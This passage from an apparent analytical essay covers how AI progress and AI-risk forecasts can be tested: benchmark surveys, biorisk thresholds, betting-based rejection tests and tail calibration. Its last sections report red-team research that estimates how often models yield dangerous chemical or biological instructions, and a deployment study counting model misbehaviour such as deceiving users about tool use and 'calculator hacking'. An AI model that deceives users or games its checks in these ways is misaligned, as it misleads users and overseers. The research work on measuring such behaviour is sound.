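| Score on MMLU (exam questions in many subjects) | 7.2% | 25% | 1.86 |
| Score on QuALITY (questions about long texts) | 20.1% | 43.5% | 1.60 |
| Olympiad gold by July 2025 | 2.3% | 8.6% | 3.74 |

For the benchmarks, suppose that each percentage is the chance the group gave to a score at least as high as the actual one. Skeptic can then bet on faster progress with the same curve as in the dates example, *f*(*z*) = 2(1 − *z*), where *z* is that chance. On MATH he multiplies his money by 2 × (1 − 0.093), or 1.81. If the Olympiad question is about winning gold by July 2025, its answer is yes or no, so he can use the experts' 8.6% as his alternative and multiply his money by 8.6/2.3, or 3.74.

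The superforecasters answered all four questions before any had settled, so the four factors must be averaged, not multiplied. Their average is 2.3, which is too low to reject the superforecasters' forecasts at the 5% level, although their product, about 20, would have been enough. Even if AI had surprised the superforecasters as much as possible on every question, the average would have been only 2.4, so this test could not have rejected their forecasts. Under the standard for reporting a test that did not reject, the forecasts therefore count as untested.

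The calculation favors Skeptic in two other ways. He chose his rule after the outcomes were known, and the Olympiad question counts only because the event came early. Another tournament question, about when the first publicly known advanced AI will appear, is still open. Against the experts, the same curve gives an average of 1.4 on the three benchmarks.

MATH was also part of a contest that the machine learning researcher Jacob Steinhardt ran from 2021 to 2023. Sarma and colleagues report that AI experts and superforecasters both underestimated progress, and that superforecasters from the platform Hypermind underestimated it the most. The Metaculus crowd and Steinhardt made the best-calibrated forecasts, though Steinhardt graded all the forecasts, including his own.

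The Metaculus crowd has also erred in the other direction, by overestimating progress. On one settled question in Metaculus' *What will be state-of-the-art performance on the MATH dataset*, the middle half of the crowd's forecast ran from 70.7% to 79.5%, and the best score was 69.6%. Skeptic would have lost at least half his money on that question with his curve. On Metaculus' *What will be the best accuracy score on the MATH dataset* (2021), the crowd's median was 95.1% and the result was 94.8%. Users could revise their forecasts until each question closed, so these narrow ranges probably date from shortly before then. They are a poor guide to how well the crowd foresees progress years ahead.

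### The AI Digest survey for 2025

The AI Digest survey, whose forecasts of OpenAI's risk levels appeared earlier, had 421 respondents. Epoch AI says they came mainly through the AI Digest's newsletter and social media, and they were not typical experts. Half expected machines to outperform people at every task by 2030, and three quarters saw more than a 10% chance that this would end extremely badly. If people who worry about AI also tend to overestimate its progress, these respondents' forecasts should have been too high.

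| Question for the end of 2025 | Median forecast | Result | 80% ranges containing the result |
|---|---|---|---|
| RE-Bench (machine learning research) | 1.1 | 1.13 | 86.6% |
| SWE-bench Verified (programming) | 88% | 80.9% | 87.0% |
| Cybench (hacking competitions) | 62% | 82% | 70.0% |
| OSWorld (operating a computer) | 60% | 72.6% | 85.8% |
| FrontierMath (very hard mathematics) | 40% | 40.7% | 76.5% |
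| Yearly revenue rate of OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI | $16 billion | $30.4 billion | 57.7% |
| Americans naming technology as the top national problem | 2% | 0.625% | 73.0% |

The respondents' median forecast was slightly too high for programming and much too low for hacking and revenue. Some respondents also gave a range they thought had an 80% chance of containing the result. About 77% of the 906 valid ranges contained it, which is close to the 80% expected if the respondents were calibrated. But the ranges cover only seven outcomes, so a single different result could have changed that percentage by several points.

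The forecast for FrontierMath looks almost perfect, partly by luck, because errors in opposite directions roughly cancelled out. While the survey was open, OpenAI announced o3, which raised the best reported score from 2% to 24%. The median forecast was about 30% below the eventual result among people who answered before the announcement, and about 10% above it among those who answered afterwards.

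Epoch AI, which co-wrote the analysis with the AI Digest and the AI Futures Project, also supplied the measurement that settled the FrontierMath question. o3 scored at most about 19% in Epoch AI's own tests, so respondents who used OpenAI's figure started from a higher score than Epoch AI measured. OSWorld's maintainers changed most of its tasks during the year. After publishing the analysis, Epoch AI raised the final OSWorld result from 66.3% to 72.6%, and the analysis's figure for the ranges may rest on the older number.

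The risk-level questions have the shortest record, with only three settled. All three rises happened, though the one in chemical and biological risk was declared as a precaution. Even if the three were independent and Skeptic had been certain of every rise, betting against the median forecasts could have multiplied his money by at most 1/(0.60 × 0.30 × 0.65), or about 8.5. A 5% test requires a factor of 20, so no outcome could have shown at that level that these forecasts were too low.

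### Scoring forecasts before the deadline

The Forecasting Research Institute collects monthly forecasts through its Longitudinal Expert AI Panel (LEAP). The panel has more than 330 experts and 60 superforecasters, according to the institute's *A Professional Superforecaster Walks Us Through His AI Progress Forecasts*. Few of the panel's questions have reached their deadlines, but AI progress has already exceeded some of the forecasts.

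The Forecasting Research Institute's *What Experts and Superforecasters Think About the Future of AI Research* covers a survey from November and December 2025 that asked about LiveCodeBench Pro (Hard), a set of difficult programming problems. The median expert expected a best score of 14% in 2026 and 33% by the end of 2030. OpenAI's GPT-5.2 scored 33% soon after the survey closed. A reader commented that the set had only 15 problems, so 14% is about two of them and 33% is five. GPT-5.2 therefore beat the 2026 forecast by about three problems. Before GPT-5.2, the four leading models had each solved one problem, and together they had solved three different ones.

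A second question concerned METR's time horizon, the length of the software tasks that an AI model can complete with a given success rate. A task's length is the time it takes a skilled person. In spring 2026, LEAP asked what the longest horizon at 80% success would be by the end of the year. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* reports median forecasts of 3.4 hours for experts, 3.5 for superforecasters and 3 for the public. On 8 May, three days before the survey closed, METR reported a horizon of 3 hours and 6 minutes for a preview of Anthropic's Mythos model.

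In October 2026, Benjamin Todd, who writes about AI and is a member of LEAP, scored these and other forecasts in *Recent AI progress wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*. He concluded that superforecasters and the public had underestimated progress most, and that AI experts had underestimated it less. In his view, company leaders were only slightly too optimistic, since what they expected within six months typically took six to 18 months.

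Todd was also grading his own forecasts. In August 2025 he predicted that AI would score 32% on FrontierMath by the end of 2026 and 97% in 2030, and it reached 94% by September 2026. He predicted a score of 23% on LiveCodeBench Pro by the end of 2026. He puts the best score at the end of 2025 at 53%, well above the 33% that the Forecasting Research Institute reported for GPT-5.2, though the two figures may refer to different sets of problems. By his count, three of his LEAP forecasts were within his stated ranges and two predicted much slower progress than occurred. He is frank about these errors, but faster progress also favours his March 2025 argument that there was a significant chance of artificial general intelligence by 2030.

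Like testing date forecasts too early, scoring in October biases the results towards underestimates, because a forecast for the end of 2026 can already have proved too low but not yet too high. Superforecasters expected OpenAI and Anthropic to have a combined yearly revenue rate of $90 billion by December, and the companies passed $100 billion by July, so that forecast counts as an underestimate. In October, Todd could say only that his own forecast of $225 billion for leading AI companies was possibly overoptimistic. The bias cannot explain the underestimate on FrontierMath, where AI came close to a forecast for 2030 more than three years early.

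Some outcomes are also still in doubt. In a December 2024 survey of more than 1,000 AI researchers, the median forecast for when AI would solve a major open problem in mathematics, such as a Millennium Prize Problem, was about 2054. OpenAI announced a solution to one of these problems in September 2026. Todd notes that formal validation could take several years, so a careful arbiter would leave the question open.

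### The virology threshold

The Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting LLM-enabled biorisk and the efficacy of safeguards* asked 46 experts in biology and biosecurity and 22 leading generalist forecasters to forecast a dangerous AI capability and the harm that might follow. They estimated the chance that people would accidentally or deliberately cause an epidemic with more than 100,000 deaths in 2028. The median expert put it at 0.3%. The participants then estimated the same risk under 13 assumptions about what AI could do. The median expert's estimate rose to 1.5% under the assumption that AI matched the best of five teams of virologists on the Virology Capabilities Test, a set of problems about laboratory experiments that have gone wrong.

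Most participants thought AI would not match the best team until after 2030. The institute and SecureBio, a biosecurity organisation, then tested OpenAI's o3 and found that it had matched the best team by April 2025, within months of the survey. The institute thinks AI had probably also met a second threshold, for long written answers about biological threats.

The missed date affects the harm forecast. Suppose one expert gave both median estimates, 0.3% overall and 1.5% if AI reached the threshold by early 2026. Let *t* be the probability she gave to AI reaching it by then. Her overall estimate must be at least *t* × 1.5%, so *t* was at most 0.3/1.5, or 20%. Her 0.3% therefore depended on AI probably not reaching the threshold in time. Once o3 passed it, her estimates implied a risk of 1.5%, unless she had learned something else. The actual medians come from different people, so they need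 not fit together this neatly.

Nobody has tested the 1.5% estimate, however. If it is too high, a Skeptic would need at least 199 years without an epidemic to reject it at the 5% level. If an epidemic occurred, a Skeptic who had bet on 1.5% against 0.3% would multiply his money by five, even if an ordinary laboratory accident had caused it. The estimates also depend on policy. The median expert put the risk at 1.25% if AI let half of all non-experts synthesise influenza, but at only 0.4% if AI companies also prevented users from bypassing their models' safeguards and the law required sellers of synthetic DNA to screen customers and orders.

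### How many separate surprises

Many of the underestimates in these records have the same cause. The model o3 alone raised the record on SWE-bench Verified from 55% to 71.7%, produced the jump on FrontierMath, and matched the virologists. A forecaster who did not expect a model like o3 in early 2025 would have been wrong on all three.

Epoch AI notes that scores on the survey's five benchmarks are closely correlated, perhaps because they all reflect one underlying ability. Todd traces his early errors largely to how he treated the faster AI progress since 2024. He didn't know whether it would last, so he often forecast something halfway between the old trend and the new one. The faster trend continued, and most of those forecasts were too low.

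By a rough calculation using the design effect formula, 15 settled questions about capabilities would carry as much information as about two independent questions if every pair had a correlation of 0.5 (15/(1 + 14 × 0.5) ≈ 1.9). With a correlation of 0.2, they would be worth about four. Nobody knows the true correlation, but a low one is implausible because a single model was behind three of the surprises.

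In the 2022 tournament, AI progress exceeded expectations on all four questions. If forecasters were as likely to be too high as too low and the errors were independent, the chance of this would be 1 in 16. If one cause drove all four errors, the chance would be 1 in 2, and their shared direction would be much less striking. The revenue forecasts add some separate evidence, because revenue depends on what customers will pay as well as on what models can do.

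Forecasters may also have learned from the surprise. The AI Digest respondents answered more than two years after the tournament and were close on most benchmarks. Todd says his forecasts improved after he corrected his assumptions at the end of 2025. Expecting every future capability forecast to be too low would mean extrapolating from perhaps two or three surprises.

### From tests of ability to forecasts of harm

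Narayanan and Kapoor do not object to forecasts of benchmark scores. In a 2026 preface to their essay in AI as Normal Technology, they write that their objection is specific to existential risk, and that Narayanan advises LEAP and thinks it extremely valuable. They argue that a forecaster can defend a probability to a sceptic only by citing past frequencies, deducing it from a theory, or appealing to her own judgement. They find every comparison class for human extinction through AI too remote. A theory can sometimes make up for the lack of a close comparison class. Astronomers can estimate the risk from asteroids, for example, because an impact is a purely physical event, but no comparable theory covers what developers, governments and future AI systems will do.

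That leaves judgement, which only the forecaster's record can support. *AIA Forecaster* (2025), a technical report on an AI forecasting system, notes in its review of earlier research that skill in one field does not necessarily transfer to another, and that specialists are often poor forecasters even in their own field. Narayanan and Kapoor add that a government needs more justification for acting on a forecast than a private decision maker does. A government that restricts the open release of AI models imposes burdens on people who may reject the forecast, and it owes them an explanation, which a number alone does not provide.

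Forecasters can reply that uniqueness is a matter of degree. Philip Tetlock, who led much of the research on superforecasters, has pointed out that no country had left the eurozone when people were forecasting a Greek exit in 2015. Forecasters could still compare a Greek exit with failed negotiations, withdrawals from treaties or forced changes of currency. The record on such questions is fairly good. EconoTimes' *Study Finds Collective Forecasts Tracked Outcomes Across 12 Domains* reports on an analysis of about a million settled questions from four forecasting platforms, which found that forecasts generally matched the frequency of events but were systematically biased in some highly consequential areas. Narayanan and Kapoor answer that even Tetlock's hardest cases are far less unusual than extinction through AI, and forecasters' record on ordinary questions does not rebut that.

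Another reply, made in Telling the Future's *Tetlock Among the Machines* (2026), is that anyone who makes a decision is implicitly forecasting what is likely to happen. A government that does nothing about AI risk because nobody can justify a probability is acting as if the probability were low. This is a good argument for stating numbers openly so that others can criticise them, but it doesn't make any particular number more reliable.

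The most useful way to connect short-term results to long-term risk is to ask forecasters beforehand how each result would change their estimates. The Forecasting Research Institute brought together 22 people who disagreed about AI. The worried group put the chance of an existential catastrophe by 2100 at 20%, and the sceptical group put it at 0.12%. Together they looked for questions that would settle by 2030 and whose answers would change their minds most. If both groups say in advance how each answer would change their estimates, an outcome in 2030 can bear on a forecast for 2100 without assuming that people who forecast benchmarks well also forecast catastrophes well. The link is still a judgement, but it is on record and others can examine it.

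The settled questions give little support to the idea that skill at short-range forecasting carries over to long-range forecasts. In the 2022 tournament, the correlation between participants' accuracy on short-range questions and their estimates of long-range risks was close to zero for every risk the Forecasting Research Institute examined. In the AI Digest survey, people who expected human-level machines by 2030 forecast the benchmark results about as accurately as those who expected them later. Karger, Rosenberg and colleagues (2025) found in *Subjective-probability forecasts of existential risk* that specialists in the tournament were more pessimistic than superforecasters about long-run threats from AI, and that four months of discussion didn't change either group's views much. Their accuracy so far gives neither group a reason to adopt the other's view.

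A near-zero correlation between forecasting accuracy and risk estimates does not rule out a moderate relationship between skill and those estimates, because 38 questions measure skill imprecisely. Suppose that differences in true skill account for only 30% of the variation in participants' scores. If true skill had a correlation of 0.3 with risk estimates, the expected observed correlation would be only about 0.3 × √0.3, or 0.16. With 169 participants, chance alone could produce a correlation of about 0.15 in either direction, so the tournament could easily have missed such a relationship. Even if more accurate forecasters did give higher or lower risk estimates, this would not prove those estimates right.

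One settled forecast was about something closer to actual harm. In *How Well Did Superforecasters and Experts Predict Wet Lab Skill Uplift*, Parry, Williams and colleagues asked 77 forecasters to predict the results of a trial in which novices with access to language models attempted laboratory tasks involved in reconstructing a virus. The median forecast was that 27% of these novices would complete the three main tasks. Only 5.2% did, compared with 6.6% of novices who had the internet but no language models. Virologists had the highest median forecast, at 40%, and superforecasters had the lowest, at 16%.

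So the forecasters who did worst on the AI benchmarks in 2022 did best here, and people who knew the laboratory work overestimated what AI would contribute. The comparison is rough, since the groups were small and contained different people. But it suggests that a forecaster's error about benchmarks shouldn't be used to correct her forecasts of harm. If benchmark scores rise twice as fast as she expected, her estimate of the probability of a deadly outbreak should not necessarily double.

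Forecasts of harm often include an assumption about when a capability will arrive, as the forecast of a 0.3% risk of an epidemic did. Settled forecasts can be used to check that assumption. If the capability arrives early, the forecaster should revise that part of her estimate. The other parts, such as how many people would misuse the capability and whether they could do the physical work, need separate evidence.

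### AI systems as forecasters

AI systems now answer general forecasting questions about as well as the best people. Hindustan Times' *Artificial intelligence now beats some of the best human forecasters* reports that in September 2026 an AI won, for the first time, the Metaculus Cup, a seasonal contest on world events. In July the Forecasting Research Institute had reported that AI systems matched superforecasters on ForecastBench, its regularly updated set of questions. *FutureEval Summer 2026 Results* (Wilson, 2026) compared ten professional forecasters with a team of the ten best AI systems. The professionals led by only 0.26 points per question, down from 20 a year earlier and far too little to rule out chance.

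Parity here means that the evaluators could not find a statistically significant difference. Telling the Future, whose author works with a company that builds AI forecasters, calls the tournament results more like exhibitions than strict head-to-head contests. Dominus (2026) examined the ForecastBench questions taken from prediction markets, where the forecaster sees the market's price. After correcting for the number of forecasters tested, Dominus found no human or AI forecaster that beat that price. Good Judgment's *What ForecastBench Doesn’t Measure (Yet)* points out that the settled questions are mostly those with the shortest horizons. The company certifies superforecasters and so has a stake in the comparison, but the point applies to human records too.

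An AI system could assign probabilities to thousands of rare AI harms in a day, but scoring those forecasts would take as long as scoring a human's. Its record on elections and data-centre laws, like a superforecaster's, is little evidence of how well it forecasts those harms. It may be least reliable on conditional questions that connect capabilities to harm, such as how likely an epidemic is if AI matches virologists. Astral Codex Ten's *The AI Forecasting Agenda* reports that about a year earlier the Forecasting Research Institute had found AI systems significantly worse at conditional questions than at ordinary ones. Specialists told its author that the systems were improving but probably still behind the best superforecasters on such questions.

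## Evidence before a rare event: revised forecasts, milder events and laboratory trials

A forecast about the year 2050 will take another 24 years to settle. Until then, an analyst can test the forecaster on how she revises her probabilities, on milder events she forecasts alongside the severe one, and on the results of laboratory trials. Each of these tests requires an assumption that a bet on the event itself does not require.

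### Betting on the next forecast

Suppose Forecaster states every month the probability that some event will happen by the end of 2030. Skeptic can buy tickets from her at a price equal to this month's probability and sell them back at next month's, without waiting for the outcome.

If she states 5%, 7%, 10%, 14% and 20% in successive months, Skeptic first spends his dollar on 20 tickets at 5 cents each. The tickets are then worth $1.40, $2.00, $2.80 and $4.00. If he sells them for $4.00, he has quadrupled his money, whether or not the event ever happens.

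This bet is fair if her probabilities are right, because the right probabilities already account for everything she expects to learn. If she expects to say 7% next month, she should say 7% now. Her forecast may still move, but the possible rises and falls, weighted by their probabilities, must cancel out. Suppose she gives an event a 5% chance within five years and thinks the risk is the same each year. After a quiet first year, she should say about 4%. This drop isn't an error, because there was also a 1% chance that the event would happen that year and raise her forecast to 100%.

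Vovk (2024), in *The diachronic Bayesian*, describes a general version of the game. In each round, Forecaster gives a probability to every possible sequence of future observations. Skeptic buys any mixture of tickets on these sequences and sells them at her new prices in the next round. For a single event, buying *s*ₙ tickets at the price *p*ₙ changes his capital to

*K*ₙ = *K*ₙ₋₁ + *s*ₙ(*p*ₙ₊₁ − *p*ₙ),

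and the last price is 1 if the event happened and 0 if it didn't. Skeptic may not go into debt, so Ville's inequality applies as before. If the forecasts are right, he has up to a 25% chance of ever reaching a capital of 4, so the example is far from a rejection at the 5% level. But if he quadrupled his money on three such questions, one after another, he would have 64.

Selling early also avoids the averaging that overlapping forecasts otherwise require. If Forecaster restates the probability of the same event every month, Skeptic can close each bet after a month and multiply the results. This doesn't work for a forecast of "the next 12 months", because next month's forecast covers a different period and is therefore the price of a different ticket.

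Vovk proves that an analyst cannot show Forecaster to be inconsistent from her revisions alone, as long as she never gives a possible outcome a probability of zero. Whatever forecasts she makes, some consistent set of beliefs and some flow of information could have produced them. She may jump from 5% to 90% overnight because she learned something that the analyst never saw. The analyst can therefore treat Skeptic's winnings as evidence of bad forecasting, but not as proof of it.

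Revisions also don't show which forecast was bad. When a forecaster goes from 5% to 20%, the first forecast may have been too low or the later one too high.

### Falling and swinging forecasts

Skeptic gains very little from betting that the event won't happen when Forecaster lowers a small probability. If she goes from 5% to 1%, a ticket that pays $1 if the event doesn't happen rises from 95 to 99 cents, which multiplies his money by only 1.04. Even a fall to 0% would multiply it by only 1.05, the same as if the deadline passed without the event. A forecaster can therefore withdraw an exaggerated warning with almost no damage to her record.

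Rises from a very low starting point are much more informative. If a forecaster started at the superforecasters' 0.01% for an AI catastrophe by 2030 and later raised her forecast to 0.2%, a Skeptic who had staked all his money on that question would have 20 times as much. That is enough to reject her forecasts at the 5% level, even though 0.2% still sounds like a small risk.

Skeptic can also profit from a forecaster who overreacts. Suppose she raises her forecast from 5% to 10% after every alarming news story and returns to 5% when the story fades. Skeptic buys at 5%, sells at 10% and holds nothing while the forecast falls. Each rise doubles his money, so five rises multiply it by 32. But these bets test only how well she responds to news. If she states 5% every month until the deadline, he wins nothing before then, whether or not 5% is right.

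### How high a correct forecast may climb

Critics like to recall that experts once gave some disaster a 20% chance and nothing happened. Pipping-Gamón and Wyner (2026), in *Extreme-Path Benchmarks for Sequential Probability Forecasts*, calculate how often this should happen to a forecaster whose probabilities are right. If her first forecast is *p*₀, the chance that she ever reaches *x* is at most *p*₀/*x*. Among events that do not happen, it is at most

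[*p*₀/(1 − *p*₀)] × [(1 − *x*)/*x*].

If her forecast starts at 5%, it may reach 20% in up to 21% of the cases where nothing happens, so a single such false alarm is unremarkable. It should reach 50% in at most 5.3% of those cases and 90% in at most 0.6%. These figures are exact if the forecast moves smoothly and upper limits if it jumps. Forecasts about AI jump a good deal, because people revise them monthly or after a major release, so the true chances may be well below the limits.

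Pipping-Gamón and Wyner tested the win probabilities that the broadcaster ESPN published during 1,832 American football games and 8,261 basketball games. If the forecasts are calibrated and neither team starts above 90%, the eventual loser should reach 90% at some point in at most about 11% of games. For each game, they calculated whether the loser's highest probability was so surprising that calibrated forecasts would produce such a result only 5% of the time. This happened in 4.6% of football games, close to the expected share, but in 7.0% of basketball games, and with so many games chance is not a plausible explanation for the excess. The basketball forecasts may have moved too much in response to events on the court, but delays, rounding or smoothing in the published numbers could have a similar effect.

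With 50 questions about AI, the difference between 5% and 7% would be one question. Rounding is also a bigger problem for rare events than for basketball. If a forecaster who rounds to whole percentages moves from 1.4% to 1.6%, she appears to go from 1% to 2%, and Skeptic doubles his money.

### When the panel or the question changes

All these calculations assume that each new probability comes from the same forecaster and refers to the same event. Surveys can easily violate this assumption. If a panel's median rises from 3% to 6% only because more worried people joined, Skeptic doubles his money although nobody changed their mind. The analyst should therefore use only forecasts from members who answered in both rounds.

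Even when a panel's membership is fixed, its median forecast can drift predictably when no member's forecast does. Suppose three members state 2%, 10% and 10%, and one of those at 10% is about to learn something that will move her forecast to 0% or 20% with equal chance. Her forecast stays at 10% on average. But the panel's median will either drop to 2% or remain at 10%, so it falls to 6% on average, and a Skeptic who knows this can expect to profit. The mean does not drift this way. Running the test on each member's own forecasts and averaging the results is safer still.

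A change of wording causes a similar problem. If a survey lowers its threshold for a serious incident from $1 billion to $100 million, the probability should rise even if no forecaster has changed their mind. The organisers can solve this by asking both versions in the same round. Skeptic then sells his old tickets at the last price for the old wording and buys new ones at the first price for the new wording.

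### Forecasts at several levels of harm

We can also get evidence early by asking for forecasts of smaller harms of the same kind. Suppose Forecaster expects 20 AI incidents a year with damage above $1 million, and a fifth as many each time that threshold rises tenfold. The last column of the table shows roughly how long Skeptic would need to reject each forecast at the 5% level if the true number were double. The estimates use the earlier result that he needs about 16 separate events to detect a twofold understatement.

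| Damage above | Incidents expected per year | Years needed if the true number is double |
|---|---|---|
| $1 million | 20 | 0.4 |
| $10 million | 4 | 2 |
| $100 million | 0.8 | 10 |
| $1 billion | 0.16 | 50 |
| $100 billion | 0.0064 | 1,200 |

The forecaster could be right about the first three levels and still be badly wrong about damage above $100 billion. Suppose that each tenfold increase in damage beyond $100 million reduces the number of incidents to two fifths, not one fifth. There would then be about 0.05 incidents a year above $100 billion, eight times her forecast, but the first three rows would be the same.

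Good results at the lower levels are evidence about the highest one only if the pattern continues beyond the largest incidents on record. There is some reason to expect this for rain and floods. Under fairly general conditions, the amounts by which outcomes exceed a high threshold follow one family of curves, and an analyst can estimate the right curve from moderately large events. But this works only if the largest events come from the same process as the others. Record floods are caused by more of the same rain that causes smaller floods, but an AI system that escapes its developer's control may have little in common with a chatbot that gives customers wrong refunds.

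Under-reporting can distort the pattern too. If incidents above $1 million are 25 times as common as those above $100 million, but a database contains half of the first group and all of the second, the first group will look only 12.5 times as large. An analyst who extends the distorted pattern to larger losses will overstate the risk of the worst incidents.

### How often and how bad

Allen, Koh and colleagues (2025), in *Tail calibration of probabilistic forecasts*, separate two things that a forecaster can get wrong about extreme outcomes. One is how often an outcome exceeds a high threshold, and the other is how far it then goes beyond it. Let *Y* be the outcome, *t* the threshold and *F*(*t*) the forecast probability that the outcome is at most *t*. A forecast is tail calibrated if two conditions hold ever more closely as *t* rises:

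- the true probability of exceeding *t*, divided by the average forecast probability of exceeding it, approaches 1,
- among outcomes above *t*, the values of *Z* = [*F*(*Y*) − *F*(*t*)]/[1 − *F*(*t*)] are evenly spread between 0 and 1.

In the example with five levels of damage, Forecaster expects four fifths of the incidents above a threshold of $10 million to stay below $100 million. An incident with exactly $100 million in damage therefore gets a *Z* of 0.8, and one with $1 billion gets 0.96. If too many values are close to 1, she has underestimated how bad large incidents become. Skeptic can bet on an excess of values close to 1 with the same kind of curve he used for forecasts of dates.

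A forecaster can meet either condition and fail the other. If she expects three times as many incidents as occur at every level above the threshold, her values of *Z* are still evenly spread, because the proportions between the levels are right. Allen and colleagues describe the opposite case, a forecaster who knows that the typical size of outcomes varies but can't tell when it will be large. On average she gives the right probability of exceeding any threshold. But extreme outcomes occur mostly when the typical size is large, and she usually hasn't noticed that it is, so almost all of them go far beyond what she thought plausible.

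Ordinary calibration doesn't guarantee calibration in the tail. The forecaster described earlier, who blends the correct distribution with a copy shifted up or down at the toss of a coin, passes the ordinary check because her values of *Z* are evenly spread over all outcomes. In one version of this example, the outcomes vary around 0 with a standard deviation of about 1.4, and the shift is 1. She then gives outcomes above 5 an average probability of 0.069%, more than three times their actual frequency of 0.020%.

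Replacing a forecast's far tail with a very different one may barely change its average score, because the far tail has so little probability. Allen and colleagues cite a proof that no proper scoring rule can reliably distinguish the true distribution from a forecast with the wrong tail, and they show that using a set of rules doesn't help. Rules that give more weight to large outcomes have the same weakness.

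The analyst has to choose a threshold low enough for a reasonable number of outcomes to exceed it. Allen and colleagues apply their method to rainfall in Europe, where new observations arrive all the time. In the AI example, five years would yield about 20 incidents above $10 million but only four above $100 million. Any claim about damage of $100 billion then depends on the assumption that the pattern continues that far.

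### Splitting a catastrophe into steps

Forecasters can also break a catastrophe into a chain of steps and estimate the probability of each one, assuming the earlier ones have happened. Multiplying these probabilities gives the probability of the whole chain.

| Step, if all earlier ones have happened | Forecast | Times the step arises in 1,000 histories |
|---|---|---|
| A developer releases a model that can guide work on pathogens | 50% | 1,000 |
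| Somebody uses it to attempt an attack | 20% | 500 |
| The attacker produces a working pathogen | 10% | 100 |
| The pathogen kills more than 10% of humanity | 1% | 10 |

The product of the four probabilities is 0.01%. Suppose the forecaster has an excellent record on questions like the first three steps, but nobody has observed the fourth. If the correct probability for the fourth step is 0.1%, the product should be 0.001%, and if it is 30%, the product should be 0.3%. Her record on the first three steps doesn't help narrow this 300-fold range. Even if somebody could run history 1,000 times, only about ten runs would reach the fourth step, so the most uncertain part of the forecast would also be the least tested.

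Nuclear plant engineers have used chains like this for half a century. Jackson and colleagues trace the practice to the Reactor Safety Study of 1975, the first large attempt to estimate the chance of a catastrophic failure by breaking it down into smaller failures. They note that the method relies on engineers being able to list in advance the ways a system can fail, which makes it a poor fit for AI systems that people use for almost anything. If the list is incomplete, the total is only a lower bound on the risk.

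The forecasts for the steps must also be conditional on one another. Jackson and colleagues think AI capabilities tend to rise together, so a model that is good at writing malware is probably also good at evading detection. Suppose a forecaster correctly gives each of these abilities a 10% chance of appearing next year. If they are independent, the chance of both is 1%, but if they always appear together, it is 10%. She could be calibrated on each ability and still be wrong by a factor of ten about the chance of both.

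In a laboratory, an experimenter can repeat every step as often as she likes. Eshra, Al-Lawati and colleagues (2026), in *Quantifying Behavioral Tails in Black-Box Language Models*, use such repetition to estimate how often a model's answers become absurdly long or repetitive, which wastes computing power. They send the model random prompts and keep those with the worst answers. They then vary these prompts to find more with answers at least as bad, and repeat the process with a higher threshold for badness each time. If a tenth of the prompts reach each of the first three thresholds and 20 of 100 reach the final one, the estimated frequency is 0.1³ × 0.2, or 0.02%. Sampling prompts directly would take 5,000 prompts to produce one expected case.

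Eshra and colleagues tested 12 models and needed as few as 200 prompts to obtain an estimate. But the results varied substantially with the method of generating random prompts, and none of these methods produces prompts like those people type. The researchers therefore warn against reading the estimates as rates of misbehaviour in actual use.

### Forecasting what a model will rarely do

Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025), in *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, checked laboratory forecasts against much larger samples. A language model can answer the same query differently each time, so a query that looks harmless after one attempt may still have a small probability of producing dangerous instructions. Jones and colleagues call this the query's elicitation probability.

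"Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors" reports that the highest elicitation probabilities, meaning the chances that a query produces the behavior being tested for, grow predictably with the number of queries. A developer can use this trend to forecast a failure that never occurred in the test. Suppose that in a test with 1,000 queries, the top 1% have a probability of at least one in 100 million, and the top 0.1% have at least one in 10,000. Written as powers of ten, the exponent has halved from −8 to −4. If it halves again with every tenfold increase in queries, the worst query in 10,000 has a probability of about 1%, and the worst in 100,000 about 10%.

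To test the method, Jones and colleagues generated 100,000 queries for each of 19 dangerous chemical and biological substances. They made forecasts from 100 to 1,000 queries by fitting the trend to the ten highest elicitation probabilities, then compared the forecasts with the results on 10,000 or more queries. The table converts their average errors into factors. It also includes a simpler method that fits a bell curve to all the queries rather than only the top ten.

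| Forecast quantity | Typical error of their method | Typical error of the simpler method |
|---|---|---|
| Highest elicitation probability of any query | 50-fold | 250-fold |
| Share of queries above a given probability | 6- to 7-fold | 2,000- to 11,000-fold |
| Chance of at least one harmful output, from 1,000 queries | 20-fold | 300-fold |

Their method is much better than the simpler one, but its average error is still large, at 50-fold. Its forecasts of the highest probability were within a factor of ten of the truth in 72% of cases, so some much larger errors raised the average. The forecasts were too low in 34% of cases, compared with 72% for the simpler method. The direction of the errors matters more for safety than their size, because a forecast that is too low can lead a developer to release a dangerous model.

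Most of these tests measured the probability of one particular sentence or keyword. In a smaller experiment, Jones and colleagues sampled whole answers and looked for a keyword anywhere in them. Their forecasts were typically off by a factor of only about 1.5. In the same experiment, they also forecast whether any query would succeed more than half the time, and they were right in 75% of cases.

Jones and colleagues drew their larger samples from the same source as the smaller ones, so they did not test what happens when people start asking different things, as attackers do once they learn how a model responds. The larger samples were also at most about a thousand times the size of the smaller ones, whereas people send models billions of queries a day.

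Other researchers estimate rare behaviour by deliberately making it common. *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions* (2026) creates an unsafe version of the model, samples answers from it, and weights each answer to correct for how much likelier it is in the unsafe version than in the original. An answer that is 1,000 times as likely in the unsafe version counts as a thousandth of an answer. With 500 samples, the method can estimate a probability of about one in 10,000, whereas 500 samples from the original model would contain such an output only about 5% of the time.

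### A forecast that real use could check

OpenAI has compared forecasts of this kind with what its models did after release. In *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment*, Williams, Sheahan and colleagues (2026) took users' conversations with an earlier model and had the new model write the next reply. Another AI model then counted how often the replies showed each of 20 kinds of misbehaviour, such as sexual content or deceiving users about tool use. After the release, the researchers repeated the count on users' conversations with the new model. For GPT-5.4, they fixed their hypotheses in advance and froze their predictions before looking at the results used to check them, though they had updated their method after the model's release.

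Over three releases, most predicted rates were within a factor of two to five of the actual rates. When a rate changed by at least half from one model to the next, the simulation predicted the direction correctly 84% of the time. Williams and colleagues also compared the simulation with a simple forecast that each rate would stay the same as for the previous model. For GPT-5.4, the simulation was better than this forecast in 11 of 20 categories but no better on the average score.

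The largest error was for a form of cheating that they call calculator hacking. They predicted 1.7 cases per 100,000 conversations, but the real rate was 35.2, about 21 times as high. Most of this error appears to come from differences between the simulated environment and the one the released model ran in. They estimate that without those differences, the largest remaining error in any category would have been about 2.5-fold.

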